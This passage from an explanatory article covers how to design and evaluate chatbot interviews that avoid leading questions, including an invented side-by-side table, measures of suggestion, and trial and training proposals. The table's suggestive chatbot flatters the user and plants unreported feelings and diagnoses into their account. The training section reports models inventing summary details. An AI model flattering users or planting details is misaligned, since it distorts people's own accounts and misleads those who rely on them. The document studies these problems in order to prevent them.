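4. Before each new question, update a private record of what the user has said and note at least two explanations that fit it.
5. Ask wh-questions about details that are still missing. Include one that people would answer differently depending on which explanation was true.
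6. Leave closed questions until last. After a "yes", ask for an example.
7. Read the account back in the user's words and ask what they would change or add.
8. Then offer an interpretation or advice, and make clear that it comes from the chatbot.

The questions follow the order of the NICHD protocol. The chatbot asks one question at a time and acknowledges each answer in words that would suit any other. If the user says "I don't know", the chatbot records that and moves on without offering a list of possibilities.

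A developer can check the wording of each message for the three signs of a leading question described by Cairns-Lee, Lawley and Tosey (2022) in *Eliciting Interview Data Cleanly Through Minimising Leading Questions*: content the person hasn't mentioned, a presupposition, and an evaluation of what they said. "What did you do then?" presupposes that the person did something, whereas "And then what happened?" presupposes only that something happened. "How did that make you feel?" sounds open but assumes that an event caused a feeling. "Is there anything else about that?" is a closed question but adds no new content.

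The chatbot notes two explanations because language models tend to test only their first guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models try to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing new sets and learning whether they fitted. The models often proposed sets that their current guess already allowed. Telling them to track two complementary rules, or to try a set with some opposite property, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

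The instruction to track two rules helped all six models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, but it made some of the others worse, including one that fell from 33% to 10%. The hidden rules were generally broad, and testing only cases that fit a guess works worst when the rule is broad. Developers should therefore check that the instruction helps the model they are using.

The main exception is when someone may be in danger. If they mention chest pain or a violent partner, or hint at suicide, the chatbot should ask direct questions at once. A child who mentions abuse needs a trained interviewer, so the chatbot should help the child reach one and not collect the account itself. Someone who can't get started with an open question may need a closed one, and someone who asks for a fact should get an answer.

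### Two conversations with the same user

In this invented example, the same user sends two chatbots the message "I've been feeling off since I changed jobs." Each row of the table shows one turn from each chatbot, with the user's answer.

| Suggestive chatbot | Revised chatbot | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "That sounds really tough, and it makes complete sense. Is it the workload or the new people?" The user answers, "Workload, I suppose." | "Tell me more about feeling off." The user answers, "It's mornings, maybe. I sort of dread them." | The suggestive reply approves an account the user hasn't given and offers two causes, both at work. The revised one only makes the feeling the topic, ahead of the job. |
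| "A heavy workload can wear you down. How long have you been anxious?" "A couple of months?" | "You said you sort of dread mornings. Tell me about this morning." "I woke at five and lay there checking my phone. Then I felt sick in the shower." | "How long" takes anxiety for granted, so the user dates a problem they never reported. The revised question keeps "sort of" and asks about one occasion. |
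| "That fits. Are you sleeping badly and struggling to concentrate?" "Yes, both." | "Tell me about checking your phone." "I wanted to see if my sister had messaged. Dad's been in and out of hospital since March." | "That fits" confirms a guess, and both symptoms test only that guess. The revised chatbot follows up a detail that has no obvious link to work. |
| "You're very self-aware. This sounds like burnout. When is it worst?" "Mornings, probably." | "Thank you for telling me. When did you start to dread mornings?" "I don't know, really." | The suggestive chatbot praises the user for agreeing and then names a condition. The revised chatbot's thanks would suit any answer. |
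| "Has the burnout affected your appetite?" "I skip breakfast sometimes." | "That's fine. What are mornings like when you're not working?" "About the same." | A skipped breakfast now looks like a symptom of burnout. The revised question helps to separate trouble at work from worry about the father. |
| "Do you feel you need a break?" "God, yes." | "When you feel sick, do you have any pain or vomiting?" "No, neither. It goes once I've eaten." | Almost anyone might say yes to a break. The revised chatbot names two symptoms because it needs to know whether the sickness calls for a doctor. |
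| "So since you changed jobs, the workload has left you burnt out and anxious. It's worst in the mornings, and you have poor sleep and trouble concentrating. Is that right?" "Yeah, I think so." | "You 'sort of dread' mornings, and it's about the same when you're not working. This morning you woke at five, checked whether your sister had messaged and felt sick in the shower. Your dad has been in and out of hospital since March. You don't know when the dread started. When I asked, you said you'd had no pain or vomiting. What would you change or add?" "It's not every morning. It's the days I haven't heard from her." | "Is that right?" is easy to answer with a yes. The revised summary draws a correction. |

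A real user might have answered the first open question with "just tired, I guess" and stopped. The revised chatbot also hasn't found the cause, because someone can worry about a parent and dislike a new job at the same time. It might now say, "You could be worried about your dad, and starting a new job might be making that harder. Those are my guesses. Would it help to talk about either?"

By this point, the revised chatbot's private record would include the following entries.

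| Subject | User's words | Who stated it first | What drew it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mornings | "I sort of dread them" | User | Open invitation |
| Father's illness | "in and out of hospital since March" | User | Cued invitation |
| When the dread began | "I don't know, really" | Nobody | Wh-question |
| Pain or vomiting | "No, neither" | Chatbot | Closed question |
| How often | "It's not every morning" | User | Request to correct the summary |

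The AI interviewer that Carmon and colleagues built keeps a similar record and feeds it back to the model with each new message, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct it. A chatbot could do the same and also record the source of each detail.

### Counting types of question

The quickest way to check a chatbot's questions is to count their types automatically. The program by Szojka and colleagues agreed with human coders 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The program usually takes less than a minute to code an interview that would take a person between half an hour and several hours.

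Kappa matters because raw agreement can mislead. Szojka and colleagues describe an earlier program that agreed with people on 87% of questions but had a kappa of only 0.55. In its training data, 83% of the questions were open, so it could have agreed with people on most questions by labeling every question open. Chatbots may ask hardly any open questions, which would create the opposite imbalance, so a developer should code a sample of the chatbot's questions by hand and calculate kappa on it.

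The program is better than a simple search for phrases. In forensic interviews, about one in four questions that began with "tell me" weren't true invitations. "Tell me if it was dark", for example, is a yes/no question.

However, the program would miss most of what is wrong with the suggestive chatbot above. It would count "How long have you been anxious?" as a wh-question, just like "When did you start to dread mornings?" It gives each turn a single code, taken from the last question, so the turn in which the chatbot calls the user self-aware and announces burnout would be another wh-question. It labels any turn without a question a non-question, whether the chatbot thanks the user or changes "dread" to "anxiety".

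A developer can cover some of these gaps by rating each sentence in a turn for the three signs of leading. Cairns-Lee and colleagues developed a scale for this, and Anugraha and colleagues adapted it for their automatic check of SparkMe. In a review of interviews conducted by experienced practitioners of the method, about 10% of the interviewers' turns were leading. This figure is a rough guide for a chatbot rather than a threshold it must meet.

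Cairns-Lee and colleagues recommend using more than one rater because borderline cases take judgement. When pairs of experts rated SparkMe and its rival on whether participants' answers remained their own, agreement was only 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Raters should also judge the wording before they see the user's answer, so that they still count a suggestion if the user accepts it without objecting.

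### The chatbot's share of the final account

The share of the final account that the chatbot introduced is a more direct measure of its influence than question counts, because a user may ignore its suggestions. If *F* is the set of details in the account and *F*<sub>c</sub> is the set of those that the chatbot stated first, the share is |*F*<sub>c</sub>| / |*F*|. A detail counts as the chatbot's if it comes from a yes-or-no answer or a picked option, or if it appears only in the summary. Details that users give in their own words when answering a wh-question count as theirs.

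The suggestive chatbot's summary contains seven details. The user supplied two of them, the change of job and the mornings. The chatbot supplied the other five (the workload, burnout, anxiety, poor sleep and trouble concentrating), or 71%. The revised summary contains nine details, and the chatbot supplied only two of them (the absence of pain and the absence of vomiting), or 22%.

Researchers have already measured something similar for the notes that ChatGPT keeps about its users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes two methods. One calculates how many of the words in a note also appear in the user's messages. The other uses a language model to judge whether the note follows from what the user wrote and to quote the relevant passage. Word matching takes little compute but counts harmless synonyms as mismatches. The language model can recognise a synonym, but it may also accept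 "anxiety" for "dread".

Either method would need a change to detect suggestion. If the chatbot mentions anxiety and the user replies, "Yes, the anxiety is bad", the word would seem to come from the user because it is now in their messages. The comparison should use only what the user wrote before the chatbot first mentioned the detail.

A share of zero isn't a sensible goal, because a chatbot could reach it by never asking about pain. It could also lower its share by leaving its own suggestions out of the summary, even if the user now believes them. The share also doesn't show whether a detail is true, since the user in the example may really be sleeping badly. The measure is most useful for comparing two chatbots with similar users.

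### Opposite guesses about the same person

Another test checks whether a chatbot's guess about a user influences the report. The developer writes a case file for a simulated user and has the chatbot interview that user twice, with the same case file each time. For one interview, the developer writes in the chatbot's hidden instructions that the user is probably burnt out, and for the other, that the user is probably bored. The two reports should agree, because the case file is the same.

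A language model's output varies from one run to the next, so some disagreement between reports will be due to chance. To measure this, the developer also runs pairs of interviews with the same guess. Suppose the reports name different main problems in 40% of the pairs with opposite guesses and 15% of the pairs with the same guess. The guess would then account for about 25 percentage points of the disagreement. Comparing the questions too would show whether the chatbot asked about different things or summarised the same answers differently.

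The developer should make the simulated user accept a share of false suggestions, say 20%, and repeat the test at other rates. Even then, the result describes the chatbot more than people.

A real person can't take the same interview twice, because the first would influence the second, so a test with people has to compare randomly assigned groups. Afterwards, every participant should be able to see what the chatbot had assumed about them.

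### A trial with a recorded event

To test whether the procedure makes reports more accurate, researchers need an event they can check the reports against. They could reuse the robbery video from Chan and colleagues' experiment and add neutral replies, which that experiment lacked. The proposed trial would randomly assign participants to six groups.

| Group | Questions | Replies to answers |
|---|---|---|
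| No interview | None | None |
| Questions only | A fixed list, including five with false details | None |
| Neutral replies | The same list | "Thank you, I've noted that" and similar |
| Ordinary replies | The same list | Whatever the model writes with its usual settings |
| Ordinary chatbot | The model's own | The model's own |
| Proposed procedure | The model's own, in the proposed order | Acknowledgements that would suit any answer |

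Comparing neutral replies with no replies would show the effect of getting any reply. Comparing ordinary replies with neutral ones of about the same length would show what a chatbot's usual agreement adds. The last two groups would test the procedure as a whole, including whether it causes people to leave things out.

A week later, an interviewer who doesn't know which group each person was in would ask them for an account in their own words, then ask about specific details. Scorers would count correct, false and missing details and record how sure people were. At the end, the researchers would tell participants which questions had contained false details.

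The trial would need more people than the original experiment, which had 50 per group. Chan and colleagues found that people gave an average of 0.48 more false answers out of five when the chatbot commented on their answers than when it followed a script. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.26, so researchers would need about 108 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.48 at the usual 5% significance level. If ordinary agreement had half the effect of the deliberate reinforcement in that experiment, they would need about 430 people per group, or nearly 2,600 in all.

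Watching a robbery video is also very different from living through a bad week at work. In a second trial, researchers could film participants, with their consent, during a frustrating group task and then have a chatbot ask them how it went. The recording would show who interrupted whom, but not how anyone felt about it.

### Training people and models to ask better questions

Feedback on question types can help human interviewers use more open questions. In *Enhancing questioning skills through child avatar chatbot training with feedback* (2023), 30 students interviewed a simulated six-year-old about possible physical abuse in four seven-minute sessions. All watched a lecture on questioning after the first session. After the second and third, 12 students also saw which types of question they had asked. Their use of open questions rose more than the other students' did, and a week later it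 was still above its starting level.

The groups were small, and a chatbot played the child. The paper also cites a review of 131 studies on all kinds of tasks, in which feedback made performance worse in more than a third of cases.

The simplest equivalent for a language model is an instruction that lists the mistakes to avoid. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) compared follow-up questions from GPT-4o and human interviewers in interviews about what people need from new software. The model's questions were about as good in general, but raters preferred them when the task focused on specific interviewer mistakes. An instruction like "Don't name a feeling the user hasn't named" may therefore work better than "Ask good questions".

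Training a model on ordinary interviews is riskier. *LLMREI* (2025), a paper on another interviewer for software projects, trained a model further on transcripts of student interviewers. The model became incoherent, sometimes lost track of the interview and once switched to a different language. Training on only the best interviews worked better than training on all of them, but the model did better still without this training.

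Reinforcement learning, which scores a model's behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, has had better results. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, used it to train a small Google model on interviews with simulated patients. Psychiatrists then played patients in interviews with the trained and untrained models, and other psychiatrists rated the transcripts without knowing which model had conducted each interview. The trained model scored higher in 46 of 60 paired comparisons. Raters found invented details, such as a summary listing symptoms nobody had discussed, in one of the trained model's interviews and five of the untrained model's, but this difference could be due to chance.

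Other systems reward the questions more directly. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), models learned to ask for details missing from a user's request, and training improved their results even when the simulated users were impatient. The method in *PCQC* (2026) also learns from questions the model never asked. During training, it uses patient information hidden from the model to work out what evidence each of those questions would have produced.

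These methods reward a model for finding information, whether or not its questions are suggestive. If a simulated patient always answers truthfully from a file, "How long have you been anxious?" can earn as much reward as an open question, and in less time. Anugraha and colleagues suggest using their interview score to train models, but that score could also reward leading questions. It would be safer to train with simulated users who sometimes accept false suggestions, and to subtract points for every false detail in the final report. Researchers would still have to test the resulting model on people.

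### Turns, warmth and missed disclosures

The clearest drawback is the length of the interviews. The trained psychiatric model took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the untrained one, and its longest interview took 165. A patient preparing for a psychiatric appointment might accept that, but someone chatting after a bad day probably won't. Letting the model decide when to stop doesn't fully solve the problem, because the models in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* then asked too few questions to recover all the missing details.

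The procedure should therefore be shorter when less depends on the answer. All eight steps may be worthwhile if the account will go to a doctor, a researcher or the chatbot's long-term notes. In an ordinary chat, one open invitation, one follow-up and a check of the user's words may be enough. Carmon and colleagues have their interviewer watch for fatigue and for signs that it has explored a moment enough, and a chatbot could use these signs to stop early.

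Many users want advice rather than a series of questions. After the user answers the first open question, the chatbot can ask, "Would you like some ideas now, or would you rather tell me more first?" This is a closed question, but it doesn't suggest anything about the user's experience. If the user wants ideas, the chatbot can give some and state its assumptions, as in "If it's mainly the early start, you could try going to bed sooner." The user can then correct the assumption if it's wrong.

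Careful questioning needn't seem uncaring, though some people will find the revised chatbot cold. The psychiatrists who played patients judged that the trained model showed 82% of the recommended communication behaviours on a checklist, compared with 65% for the untrained one. They reported that it more often expressed care and encouraged them to take part. But they were acting, and a person in real distress may need more comfort than the procedure provides.

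A more serious drawback is that a user who has to raise every subject unaided may never mention drinking, debt or a violent partner. Even the trained psychiatric model, which was supposed to ask about such things, left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of its simulated interviews. In conversations designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, it underestimated the urgency of a danger 12.9% of the time, down from 30.5% before training. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a filter on the model's output can't catch a question the model failed to ask.

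A short set of direct questions near the end would reduce this risk and help people who struggle to describe their experience in writing. Carmon and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewer, which accepts only words, may favour articulate participants. If a user can't say more than "off", offering a few words might be the only way to continue, provided the chatbot records that it supplied them.
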